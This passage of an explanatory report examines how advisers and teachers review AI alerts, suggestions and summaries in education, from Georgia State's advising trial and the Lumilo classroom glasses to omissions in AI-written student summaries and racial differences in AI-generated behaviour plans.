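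Some universities also had alert systems that didn't notify anyone, so advisers had to search the data for students in trouble. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers at the other universities in the trial, and the evaluators credit the quality of its alerts and student support for its success. These explanations are plausible, but it is impossible to tell which differences mattered because only one university succeeded.

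Black students accounted for nearly all of the gain in graduation at Georgia State. Their six-year rate was 70% with intensive advising and 55% without, while for other students the rates were 69% and 68%. The evaluators point out that Black students had more contact with their advisers, but the difference of about two contacts per student over four years (23.3 compared with 21.2) seems too small to explain much of the gap.

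Druchyna and colleagues found no significant differences by race in a smaller group of 745 students, but by their own calculation they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. They also found that race didn't help predict which advice students received once they accounted for other characteristics.

### The recording form

After each contact with a student, the trial's advisers filled in a form. They chose one reason for the contact from a list that included a scheduled meeting, a request from the student and an alert from the advising system. They also recorded how they had made contact, ticked any of 20 kinds of advice (which the researchers call interventions) and could add a comment. The kinds of advice included correcting a course schedule, seeing an instructor, dealing with a financial problem and seeking disability services.

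Over four years, five advisers logged 5,269 meetings, some by telephone or email, and wrote 1,888 comments. About 36% of meetings therefore have a comment. After removing students with incomplete data, Druchyna and colleagues were left with 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 1,594 comments.

The log covers only students with intensive advising, and the advisers chose what advice to give each of them. The lottery therefore doesn't help anyone work out which advice was good.

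### Three conditions for expert advice

In an example the researchers base on a real case, a student had a health condition that ruled out walking long distances. The adviser worked out a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student got high grades that term. The example resembles Paul Meehl's man with the broken leg, because the student's records would have given a formula no basis for recommending that schedule.

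Druchyna and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

1. The advice helps. The student does better with this schedule than they would have done without it.
2. The adviser gives it because of something the database doesn't contain, in this case the health condition. A schedule that the adviser recommends to everybody doesn't count, nor does one that follows automatically from the software's output.
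3. The advice helps more because of that missing fact. The compact schedule does more for this student than it would for an otherwise identical student who can walk without difficulty.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If shorter walks between classes raised everyone's grades equally, the university could give every student a compact schedule, and the adviser's knowledge of the health condition would not improve the choice of schedule.

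### Why outcomes can't prove expertise

Even perfect records of advice and results can't show whether these conditions hold. The researchers prove this by constructing two situations that would leave identical records. Here is their proof with numbers filled in.

A hypothetical adviser has 800 students, all of whom will fail a course without advice. She knows that 400 of them have a problem that no database records. She advises all 400, and they all pass. She also advises 200 of the others, and 100 of those pass. A second adviser also has 800 students but knows nothing about them. He advises 600 of them, chosen at random, and 500 pass.

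In both cases, 600 students get advice, 500 of them pass, and no other students pass. The first adviser used her knowledge well and the second had none to use, but the university's records would look the same. To tell the advisers apart, somebody would have to know why they chose the students they did.

### Swapping the advice between similar students

The researchers could still test a weaker claim, that advice was linked to results in a way that students' records don't explain. They adapted a test that Alur and colleagues developed for predictions.

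First, they paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly the same, including age, gender, school grades, test scores, credits already earned and how much their families could contribute to costs. They left out race because Georgia State's alerts don't use it. Then, for each kind of advice, they measured how strongly receiving it in a given term was associated with a good result, such as an average grade of at least 3.5 that term.

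Next, for each pair, a computer swapped the two students' advice with a probability of one half and left their grades alone. It repeated this process 1,000 times. If the advice has no link with grades beyond what the records explain, the swapped versions should match the grades about as well as the real advice does. If nearly all of them match less well, the advisers' choices contain information that the records don't.

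In a constructed example with ten pairs of students, only one student in each pair got help with a degree plan, and only one got high grades. In nine of the pairs, the student with the help got the high grades. After random swapping, either student in a pair is equally likely to be the one with high grades. Swapped data would show at least nine such pairs only about 1% of the time, so the link between help and grades is probably real. If the student with the help had done better in only six pairs, swapped data would show at least that many 38% of the time, and the link could easily be chance.

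Pairs in which both students got the advice, or both got high grades, cannot affect the result, because swapping leaves the match unchanged. Most of the real pairs were like this. Of the 800 pairs in the tests on grades, at most 121 could affect the result for any one kind of advice.

Five of the 20 kinds of advice passed the test:

| Advice | Times given | Result measured | Pairs where the advised student did better | Pairs where the advised student did worse |
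|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making or reviewing a degree plan | 1,810 | High grades | 70 | 41 |
| A recommended schedule | 1,601 | Enrolled next term | 24 | 8 |
| Making an appointment | 1,035 | High grades | 45 | 76 |
| Problems with progress towards the degree | 666 | High grades | 35 | 63 |
| Correcting the schedule | 503 | High grades | 32 | 55 |

After correction for the number of tests, all five p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05, just below the usual threshold. The researchers found no significant link between advice in the first year and students' results after four years.

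### How the researchers got "two out of three"

These five kinds of advice accounted for 5,615 (67%) of the 8,385 times that advisers gave any of the 20 kinds. From this share, the paper estimates that two out of three interventions were plausibly expertly targeted.

Druchyna and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting. The adviser who picked 600 students at random would pass easily, because his advice worked. The 67% also includes every use of an intervention that passed, so if advisers used private knowledge in only 50 of the 1,810 cases involving degree plans, all 1,810 would still count.

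The test can also fail to detect expertise, particularly in rare kinds of advice. Advisers twice told students to seek disability services and nine times told them to see a medical professional. Missing context probably mattered a lot in those cases, but they are far too few to test.

Degree plans and recommended schedules, the two most common kinds of advice, have the least stable results. The researchers tried six cut-offs for high grades, and the link with degree plans was significant only at 3.5. The link between recommended schedules and enrolment was no longer significant (p = 0.16) when they left out students assigned to one adviser whose tick boxes were unreliable, although the paper says the results were unchanged. The table for that check probably repeats the original grade results by mistake, since all 40 match to six decimal places. Without these two kinds of advice, the share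 falls from 67% to 26%.

A more basic problem is that the paired students were alike only when they enrolled. Two students with the same school grades could be paired even if one of them later failed two courses. An adviser who warned that student about her progress may simply have read her university transcript. The researchers left out such later records because the test isn't designed for data that recur over time, but an alert system that looks for students falling behind presumably uses them. The test therefore shows, at most, that advisers used information from outside the enrolment records, which is a weaker finding than that they used facts missing from every database.

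### Why good advice can go with bad grades

Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with lower grades. This is probably because advisers gave them to students who were already in trouble, though the advice could also have done harm. Suppose a call from an adviser raises the chance of high grades from 30% to 40% for students who miss appointments, while other students have a 60% chance. The students who got a call would still do worse than the other students, even though the call helped them.

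The comments support this explanation. Of the 166 reasons the researchers counted advisers giving for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 were that the student had missed one, hadn't booked one or seemed disengaged.

The opposite problem affects recommended schedules. A student who asks which courses to take next term is probably planning to come back, whatever the adviser says. In all 243 comments that gave a reason for recommending a schedule, the reason was that the student had asked to discuss it. The adviser may therefore contribute little to the link between recommended schedules and enrolment.

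### What advisers wrote

The best evidence that advisers used context missing from the data comes from individual comments. One student was struggling in maths and wanted to withdraw and take the course in the summer instead. The adviser agreed, partly because the student had already taken two summer classes. Another student wanted a break from maths but needed more credits, and the adviser strongly encouraged them to take the course in the autumn. The two requests would look much the same in a database, but the students' reasons led to opposite advice.

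Another student was at university mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go. The adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. A student who planned to transfer to Georgia Tech learned that not all of their computer science courses would count there. Advisers also wrote about a student living with friends and relatives while their mother looked for housing, and one who had stopped attending and had no textbooks. Greek teachers said an AI would miss circumstances like these.

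Such stories are rare in the log, however. The researchers counted 318 reasons for six kinds of advice, three that had passed the test and three that hadn't. Only eight concerned personal circumstances such as health, family hardship or transport. The most common reasons were disengagement, mostly missed or unbooked appointments (109), and registration problems caused by unpaid bills or other financial holds (56). A university's booking and payment systems could record most of these.

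Advisers also seldom explained themselves:

| Advice | Meetings | With a comment | With a reason for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or reviewing a degree plan | 2,384 | 484 | 6 |
| A recommended schedule | 1,915 | 791 | 243 |
| Making an appointment | 1,343 | 347 | 157 |
| Problems with progress towards the degree | 972 | 58 | 27 |
| Correcting the schedule | 756 | 64 | 36 |

(These counts are higher than those in the table of test results, probably because the test left out summer terms and counted repeated advice in the same term only once.)

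Degree plans make up nearly a third of the 5,615 interventions, yet only six comments explain why an adviser worked on one, so the comments can't show whether the others involved private knowledge. For recommended schedules, the researchers found another 81 cases in which an adviser had explicitly fitted the schedule to the student. They consider this a vast undercount, because they excluded cases where the connection seemed obvious but the adviser hadn't stated it. This rule was sensible because the researchers hoped to find expertise.

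### Three advisers, three kinds of notes

Two of the five advisers left too few comments to compare. The other three differed a great deal:

| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 843 | 364 | 395 |
| Mention the software's or university's progress benchmarks | 59% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Describe the student's mood or behaviour | 5% | 4% | 24% |

Adviser 3 commented on a wider range of topics and mentioned students' feelings much more often. In one comment, the adviser described a student who was very anxious about university and a career, encouraged them to get some experience of the field and told them about the counselling centre. The researchers call this style holistic and describe the other two advisers as more focused on academic matters.

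In a one-page conference summary, also called *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues report that one style of advising brought out more holistic information about students and was associated with better graduation rates. The full paper is more cautious, reporting that Adviser 3's students tended to do better but that the differences between advisers weren't statistically significant. The study compares only a handful of advisers, so it can't separate the effect of an adviser's style from the effects of their experience, their students or anything else about them.

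The comments don't show who relied most on the software, either. Adviser 1 may have consulted it far more than the others, or may just have mentioned it more often.

### The missing risk scores

Druchyna and colleagues did not have access to the historical risk scores or the details of the model. This is the main gap for understanding human review. The study can't show which students the software rated as at risk, whether advisers looked at the scores before meetings, or whether they agreed with them.

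The form let advisers record that an alert had prompted a contact, but not whether the alert was right. An adviser who dismissed an alert as false and did nothing had no contact to log. Nobody can therefore calculate how many of the software's errors the advisers corrected, or how many correct alerts they ignored. The trial shows that students benefited from advisers who had alerts, time and their own knowledge, but not that the advisers improved on the alerts. The researchers recommend that future studies keep the software's outputs along with advisers' descriptions of how they used them.

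### Tick boxes and free text

Tick boxes are quick to fill in and easy to count, and the swapping test would have been impossible without them. But the boxes on this form didn't record why an adviser did something. For the student who couldn't walk far, the adviser probably ticked "advised about recommended schedule", as advisers did in some 1,900 other meetings, and the health condition appears only in the comment.

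Some boxes also overlapped. In three quarters of the meetings where advisers ticked "adjust course balance", they also ticked a box for correcting the schedule or for problems with progress. In four years, Adviser 1 used only 10 of the 20 boxes, and only four of them more than 100 times, even when the comments described other kinds of advice.

Free text lets advisers record reasons that the form's designers didn't anticipate. The researchers found many different reasons behind each kind of advice, most of them uncommon, so a list of checkboxes covering them all would be too long to use. But comments were optional, and an empty comment field is hard to interpret. It may mean that nothing unusual came up, or that the adviser had to see the next student.

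A better form for reviewing alerts could be shorter. It would show the alert and ask whether the adviser agreed, and she would have to answer even if she took no action. If she disagreed, she would choose between an error in the records and a fact missing from them, and add a sentence of explanation. The university could then count the disagreements and later check when advisers had been right, and the next adviser would know why a colleague had dismissed an alert. Advisers would need time for this, and would find it more easily with 150 students than with 300.

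### Who should see the notes

Druchyna and colleagues point out that collecting more structured data about students raises privacy concerns that conversations with an adviser can avoid. A conversation about a family's housing problems, for example, stays between the student and the adviser unless the adviser writes it down. The researchers paraphrased some of the comments they published and changed all gendered pronouns to "they", because a few personal details can be enough to identify somebody.

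An adviser can often protect a student's privacy by recording what the student needs instead of the reason. A colleague who reads "Needs classrooms close together" knows what to do without learning the diagnosis. "Absences explained, no action needed" would be enough to clear many flags. But a reviewer checking the decision later has less information, so a university might keep the details in a separate file that few people can open.

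### Should the model learn from the notes?

Advisers sometimes knew things the model didn't, such as credits from another institution or placement test results that weren't yet in the database. Gaps like these are the strongest reason to give the model advisers' notes, but the university should correct the official records in any case. That would improve the risk scores without giving the model private comments.

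Personal circumstances are harder to use. Many are rare, so a model would see few examples to learn from, and the researchers note that motivation and engagement are notoriously difficult to measure. Advisers also keep notes unevenly. A model trained on comments about students' moods would have far more comments about Adviser 3's students than about Adviser 2's, so differences between advisers could look like differences between students. The model might also learn to associate calls from an adviser with poor outcomes, because advisers call students who are already struggling. That association could make its predictions more accurate, but it would be a poor reason for advisers to stop calling.

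Students may also say less if they know where the information goes. A student who tells her adviser that she has nowhere to live expects help, and might keep quiet if she thought saying so would raise her risk score. The note can also stay in the data long after she has found a home.

Druchyna and colleagues suggest using software to support advisers' judgement instead of trying to copy it. The software could take over routine administrative tasks, which would leave more time for conversations, or help train new advisers in the strategies of experienced ones. Neither use would require adding a student's private circumstances to her risk score.

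## AI suggestions to teachers during lessons

A teacher whose class is working with tutoring software has to review alerts in seconds, with the students in the room, whereas advisers at Georgia State University could open a student's record and think before responding. The software sets each student maths problems, checks every step and offers hints, while the teacher walks around and decides whom to help. In the most careful test of alerts for such lessons, students learned more when their teacher wore Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that showed who was struggling, idle or misusing hints. Teachers were free to ignore any alert, which makes it hard to find out how often they did so and whether they were right.

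### What teachers wanted to see and control

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) describe in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* how they began designing Lumilo by asking five middle-school maths teachers what superpowers they would like in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes, and to know who was truly stuck and who was almost there and needed only a nudge. They explained that students often raise their hands without needing help, while those who need it most are the least likely to ask. The teachers were less interested in knowing whether students had mastered a skill, although tutoring software usually reports an estimate of this.

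In interviews, teachers also complained that software told them things they already knew. One gave the example of a student who made slow progress only because she was deliberate. The teachers wanted software to take such knowledge into account and alert them only when something conflicted with their expectations.

The researchers then showed five teachers sketches of possible tools. The teachers consistently rejected a tool that would nudge them to leave one student for another. "As an educator, you know when you've got other kids to deal with," one said. They much preferred a display that showed who might need help and left the choice to them, partly because they sometimes wanted to help a student who was close to understanding before one who was badly stuck.

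Four of the first five teachers had asked to know which students were making careless errors. But when teachers tried a mock-up, wearing plastic frames and seeing students labeled this way in a picture of a class, all of them were uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation. Lumilo's main indicators instead described what students did in the software: being idle for at least two minutes, struggling to master a skill after three or more attempts, guessing rapidly or abusing hints, or doing well.

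The glasses showed these as icons above students' heads, because teachers worried that a separate screen would distract them from students' faces and body language. Only the teacher could see the icons. The teacher could select a student to see which skills were causing trouble, with examples of recent mistakes. Teachers often used the examples to second-guess the software's diagnosis. These examples were the student's own work, which a maths teacher is well qualified to judge, whereas the experiments on explanations used highlighted words and written reasons.

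Teachers also wanted to override the tutoring software, for instance by freezing every screen during an impromptu explanation or sending the whole class a quiz question. The researchers focused on informing teachers and left such controls for later.

### The classroom experiment

Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe an experiment, first published in 2018, with 343 students in 18 classes taught by 8 teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

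| Condition | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Students' screens, by looking over their shoulders |
| Plain glasses | Any student's screen from across the room |
| Lumilo | The same, plus the icons and details of each student's difficulties |

Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with the tutoring software for two lessons and then took another test. The researchers compared the results of the 286 students who had not missed a day. Students gained significantly more when the teacher wore Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. The plain glasses accounted for part of the benefit, so that part came from the monitoring itself and the rest came from the icons and details.

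The headset also recorded where the teacher was standing. With Lumilo, teachers spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test, and these students gained more than low scorers in the other two conditions. High scorers did about equally well in all three. Teachers using Lumilo spent an average of only 24 seconds on each visit and often just asked a question such as "So what should you do next?"

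This is good evidence that the alerts improved teachers' choices, especially because the plain glasses controlled for the novelty of wearing a headset. But the experiment covered only two lessons on one topic, and all the teachers had taught maths for at least five years and had used such software before. Because every class had a teacher, the experiment measured what the AI's information added to a teacher's judgement. It did not test whether that judgement improved on the AI's alerts, so students might have gained just as much if their teachers had simply gone wherever the icons pointed.

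In the earlier classroom trials, Lumilo alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student's partner had broken up with them at the weekend, so the teacher let the student take the day off from maths. The alert was correct, but telling the student to get back to work would have been the wrong response.

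Lumilo remained a prototype. The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* described the glasses as not ready for the market and too heavy to wear for long. Members of the same research group later designed other tools. In *Pair-Up*, Yang, Echeverria and colleagues worked with five teachers and 199 students on technology that helps teachers move students between individual and collaborative work during a lesson. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), part of the US Department of Education, has since given Carnegie Mellon University almost $2 million to develop and pilot a new smart-glasses tool by June 2027, according to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

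### Lesson suggestions in Dutch primary schools

Teachers have more time to review suggestions when they plan lessons than when they teach. De Mooij, Vermeire and colleagues (2025), in *The role of teacher-AI collaboration in curriculum adaptivity*, studied a Dutch tool that suggests how many arithmetic lessons a topic needs, in what order to teach them and which students should repeat a lesson. The abstract describes 20 teachers who increasingly followed the suggestions over a school year, but the results come from four expert teachers, whose weekly diaries cover about three months. About 20 teachers were due to take part in a second round from January 2025.

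The researchers had not yet analysed the software's logs, so they give no figures for how often teachers followed, changed or ignored suggestions, or how those rates changed over the year. The diaries record trust and workload. Trust rose overall, most among teachers who started with little. Some teachers' workload went up and down at first, then settled, and most reported slightly less work than before. Rising trust, like the low override rate on the study platform Studitory, doesn't show that the suggestions were good, and the study didn't measure whether they were.

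In interviews, two teachers said they let the tool choose which students should repeat a lesson but still compared its choice with their own. One of them explained, "In the end, I'm responsible for their learning process." Other teachers expected to check less as their trust grew. Some began to monitor the tool more closely when a suggestion didn't match what they had observed in class. Adjusting checks in this way is sensible, but teachers who already check less will notice fewer mismatches.

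A larger pilot followed with Snappet Copilot, apparently a later version of the tool. Teachers can ignore, adjust or accept its suggestions, according to *From co-creation to co-implementation*, a page by NOLAI, the Dutch national laboratory for AI in education. The pilot started in four schools and has grown to 24. NOLAI's *State secretary Becking visits AI pilot at school* reports that teachers at one of them told a visiting government minister they knew their students better than any AI could, but could no longer imagine working without the AI's information.

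Even a complete log of accepted suggestions might poorly reflect how teachers use them. Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate (2025), in *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice*, found that teachers in Flanders tended to create new lessons instead of adapting the ones their software suggested. The software also suggested individual exercises, games and videos, so a new lesson could still include some of those, and a count of accepted lessons would miss them.

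### Which students got help

In April 2026, North Carolina State University announced that teachers using AI tutoring tools "tend to help the same kids repeatedly" (*Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly When Using AI-Powered Tutoring*, 2026). The underlying study, *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), found that teachers responded both to whether a student had been helped before and to whether the student was currently idle. The repeated help therefore does not mean that teachers visited familiar students instead of those the software had identified.

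One study used a year of data from 339 students in 14 American classes that used the maths tutoring software MATHia. The teachers had a dashboard called LiveLab, with a button labelled "Mark as Helped" that they could press after helping a student. Students with no earlier recorded visit received one in 2.6% of their sessions, compared with 6.8% for students the teacher had helped before.

An earlier analysis of largely the same data, by Jin, Borchers and colleagues, in *Who to Help?*, also looked at students who were struggling or asking the software for hints. The table gives the main results of both analyses as odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that a visit was more likely:

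| Student's situation | Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped in an earlier session | 2026 | 1.32 | 1.19 to 1.46 |
| Idle | 2026 | 2.74 | 1.83 to 4.11 |
| Idle | 2025 | 3.26 | 1.42 to 7.50 |
| Asked the software for a hint | 2025 | 1.70 | 1.37 to 2.11 |
| Struggling | 2025 | 0.78 | 0.22 to 2.75 |

For a student with a 3% chance of a visit, an odds ratio of 1.32 would raise the chance to about 4%, and one of 2.74 to about 8%. Idleness therefore had the stronger link with visits. But visits may have caused some of the idleness, because a student who stops typing for two minutes to talk to the teacher also counts as idle.

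The raw gap between 2.6% and 6.8% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7. The odds ratio falls to 1.32 in a model that accounts for idleness, session size and lasting differences between students and between classes. Much of the apparent preference for familiar students may therefore exist because some students, or some whole classes, received more help all year.

Teachers recorded visits in 364 of the 9,565 student sessions. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about half of these visits were the student's first on record. Still, about half of the students had no recorded visit all year.

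Students who received help in one session were more likely to receive it in the next. After the researchers accounted for this, students who had been idle were slightly less likely to be helped in the next session. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because teachers treat idleness as a passing problem but see students they have helped as needing follow-up.

### Did teachers ignore good advice?

The Lumilo experiment gives some reason to think that teachers overlook students who need help. When the glasses showed students' difficulties, teachers spent more time with low-scoring students, who then learned more. In the MATHia classes, struggling students were more likely to ask the software for hints, but the researchers found no sign that teachers were more likely to visit them. But that estimate is very imprecise and is consistent with either a large increase or a large decrease in visits.

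It is also unclear whether the MATHia teachers received any advice about struggling students. LiveLab showed them which students were idle, but the researchers identified struggling students by applying their own rules to the logs. NC State says teachers had access to all the study's data through their dashboards. Even if the dashboards showed a student's errors, a teacher had to look for them, whereas a Lumilo icon was visible at a glance.

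Alternatively, the teachers may have known something the dashboard didn't show. Jin and colleagues interviewed nine maths teachers, who described watching for frowns, slumped shoulders, language barriers and students who needed a break because they were upset. The logs didn't record any of this, or whether a classmate was helping. One teacher said that students could solve their problems with teammates about 70% of the time, so a teacher might reasonably leave a stuck student alone while a classmate helped.

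Repeated visits can also be good teaching, since a student who needed help on Monday may well need it on Wednesday. The study found that teachers were less likely to visit students who had just mastered new skills, as one would expect if they were responding to students' needs. But the researchers point out that some students may ask for help more often or sit where the teacher usually walks, which would explain repeated visits without any special knowledge or bad judgement by the teacher.

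The learning results are inconclusive. Students tended to learn more in sessions when they got help, but no more than expected in the next session. As with the advisers' calls at Georgia State, the visits could still have been useful if teachers chose the students who found the work hardest.

The records are also incomplete. The researchers chose classes whose teachers used the button most, yet those teachers recorded a visit in only about 4% of student sessions. If teachers were more likely to press the button for students they were already watching, the data would exaggerate how often they returned to the same students.

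On this evidence, students' continuing need for help explains the repeated visits at least as well as teachers' neglect of the dashboard does. The case that teachers missed students is stronger for those who were struggling quietly, but their teachers may not have received any alerts about them.

### An override that leaves no record

A teacher can override an alert by walking past the student without stopping. She doesn't have to get permission or fill in a form, so she can dismiss a false alarm with a glance. This suits a lesson, but it makes the quality of her overrides almost impossible to measure.

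Suppose software flags 12 students during a lesson and the teacher visits five. Of the other seven, she knows that two work slowly and sees classmates helping another two. She runs out of time for two more and never notices the last alert. In the log, all seven appear as alerts without visits. If the developers treat them all as false alarms, they will make the software less sensitive to students who needed help, but if they treat them all as missed alerts, they will add reminders the teacher doesn't need.

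The "Mark as Helped" button doesn't solve this problem because, like the advisers' form at Georgia State, it records only what the teacher did. Asking for a reason every time would take a lot of time. If each reason took ten seconds to give, explaining seven ignored alerts would take about as long as visiting three students.

Some designs keep ignored alerts in view. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a dashboard for programming classes on which a red badge shows how many alerts remain unresolved. The badge doesn't record why the instructor left an alert alone, and it might encourage instructors to clear alerts just to lower the number. Jin and colleagues suggest listing the students a teacher has seldom visited, or limiting repeated visits with "soft caps". The list would let the teacher decide whom to visit, but the caps sound much like the nudges that teachers rejected during Lumilo's design.

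Researchers can also record what the teacher looks at. In ten classes, Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues used a mixed-reality tool to measure teachers' gaze, the student details they opened and the students they visited. Such data could help distinguish alerts a teacher never saw from those she saw but didn't act on, but the school would have to track her eyes throughout the lesson.

More detailed records would affect students' privacy too. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up educational chatbots, teachers wanted flags so that they wouldn't have to check every student's conversations. One warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times." A note about a student's break-up would be even more intrusive, and maths software shouldn't store one.

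A school could instead ask teachers about a small random sample of the alerts they didn't act on. After each lesson, the software would show the teacher three of these alerts, and she would choose "false alarm", "someone else helped", "no time" or "didn't see it" for each. Over 100 lessons, that would produce 300 answers without recording anything about a student's private life. Teachers would misremember some alerts, so it would be best to ask before the next class arrives.

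## AI-written summaries and support plans

An AI-written summary of a student's record is harder to check than a classroom alert. An alert contains one claim, which the teacher can often check by looking at the student. A summary may contain twenty, and the teacher can't tell what it has left out without reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A tool that writes support plans can also treat groups of students differently even though each plan looks reasonable to the teacher who reviews it.

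### A summary that leaves out a death

In this constructed example, a school is preparing for a meeting about Daniel, who is fifteen. His record for the autumn has six entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| September and October | Absent 1 day out of 40 |
| 4 November | Counsellor's note: Daniel's mother died at the weekend. He is staying with his aunt. |
| November and December | Absent 11 days out of 33 |
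| 14 November | Detention for arriving late |
| 25 November | Detention for leaving class without permission |
| 9 December | Detention for arguing with a teacher |

An AI tool turns this into a summary for the meeting:

> Daniel began the year with excellent attendance, missing only one day in September and October. Since November he has missed 11 of 33 school days and received three detentions, for lateness, leaving class without permission and arguing with a teacher. The team may want to consider an attendance contract and clearer expectations for behaviour.

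Every fact in the summary is correct, so a teacher who checked each one would find nothing to change. But an attendance contract is a poor response to a bereavement. Anyone would notice the missing note in a record of only six entries, but a real record may run to dozens of pages, and a teacher with time to read them all wouldn't need the summary.

The AI had the relevant fact because the counsellor had written it down, as advisers at Georgia State sometimes did, but the fact didn't reach the people at the meeting.

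### How often reviewers notice omissions

No published study seems to have tested how often teachers or counsellors catch errors in AI summaries of student records. The closest work in schools is the Colleague AI pilot in Washington State, where the software summarised students' conversations with its chatbot. Liu and colleagues report that teachers rated more than 140 of these summaries and judged about two thirds complete. These ratings are the teachers' opinions and weren't checked against known errors, so they can't show how many omissions the teachers missed.

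Teachers found a mistake in a related feature, which describes each student's progress using only activity on the platform. The feature tended to describe curious students who had spent their chats testing the AI as less engaged and in need of academic support.

Hospitals have better measurements, though medical records differ from school records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the notes being summarized. The true number of omissions was probably higher, since physicians could report only those they noticed.

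That tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at once. Newer models can read far more, but they still leave things out. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays. Software that searches for omissions found an average of 5.6 per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful.

Some omissions occur because the tool has no information about what the reader needs. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used the same instructions for emergency physicians and family doctors, who look for different facts. A school would have the same problem if its software wrote one kind of summary for both disciplinary hearings and support meetings.

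AI-written summaries seem particularly likely to omit background about a patient's life. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products that write up consultations and found that 84% of their errors were omissions. They advise doctors to check especially for missing medications and psychosocial details, which would include a death in the family. Invented statements were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors.

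People also leave things out of summaries. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, which suggests that many of these details weren't very important. Reviewers in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* rated one-line AI summaries as more complete than physicians' own, but thought the physicians' summaries had more contextual nuance. A school should therefore compare an AI summary with what a busy counsellor would otherwise write, which might also be incomplete.

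Limited evidence suggests that reviewers catch invented statements more easily than omissions. The same audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed it. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, reported by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *CARE*, clinicians working without assistance found only about half of the omissions. A teacher with five minutes to review a draft before a meeting would probably find fewer.

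### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In August 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, published a risk assessment of AI assistants for teachers. It covered Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the category "Moderate Risk" (Common Sense Media, 2025).

The researchers tested two of the tools, Gemini and MagicSchool, for racial bias in behaviour plans. They wrote one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and changed only the student's name. They ran it 50 times with names associated with white people and 50 times with names associated with Black people, half of them male and half female, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

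Plans for the students with Black-associated names were more punitive and less supportive overall than those for the other students. Gemini's plan for Annie called for "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for desired behaviour. Kareem's plan covered defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but not positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

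A teacher who saw only one of these plans would find nothing alarming in it. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025) that individual plans for students with Black-associated names seemed "pretty good", and that he noticed the differences only when he compared the two full sets. In Coffey's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025), he said such bias may be visible only "at the aggregate level", since a teacher who generates one plan at a time has nothing to compare it with.

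Google turned off the Classroom shortcut that prompted Gemini for behaviour strategies while it did more testing. But Google and MagicSchool said they couldn't reproduce the findings. MagicSchool also said it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names.

The news reports quote a few plans and describe the general pattern, but they don't give the share of plans in each group that included elements such as positive reinforcement. The quoted plans alone can't establish bias, because a chatbot gives different answers even when the prompt and name stay the same.

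The companies' failure to reproduce the result doesn't settle the matter either, because they may have used different names, wording or model versions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of apparent bias depended on which cue signalled a person's group. It also cites a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran of AI decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the applicants' names, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Bias in behaviour plans is plausible, but its size and whether it persists in current versions are uncertain.

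### Why one plan can't reveal the pattern

Suppose a tool recommends praise and rewards in 80% of its plans for white students and 60% of its plans for Black students with the same problems. A teacher receives a plan for a Black student that doesn't recommend them. One in five white students would also get such a plan, so she can infer almost nothing about bias from this one.

If somebody generated 50 plans for each group, about 40 in one group and 30 in the other would recommend praise. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. If the true rates were 80% and 70%, a tester would need about 300 plans per group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Few teachers will write that many behaviour plans in their careers, and their students will differ in much more than their names.

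*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which reports an experiment on IEPs written by a GPT model, similarly describes racial differences as "harder to detect in a single generation" than the model's more obvious mistakes. The differences it lists met only a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1), so some may be due to chance. The racial differences in Wisconsin's false alarms also appeared only when researchers compared many students.

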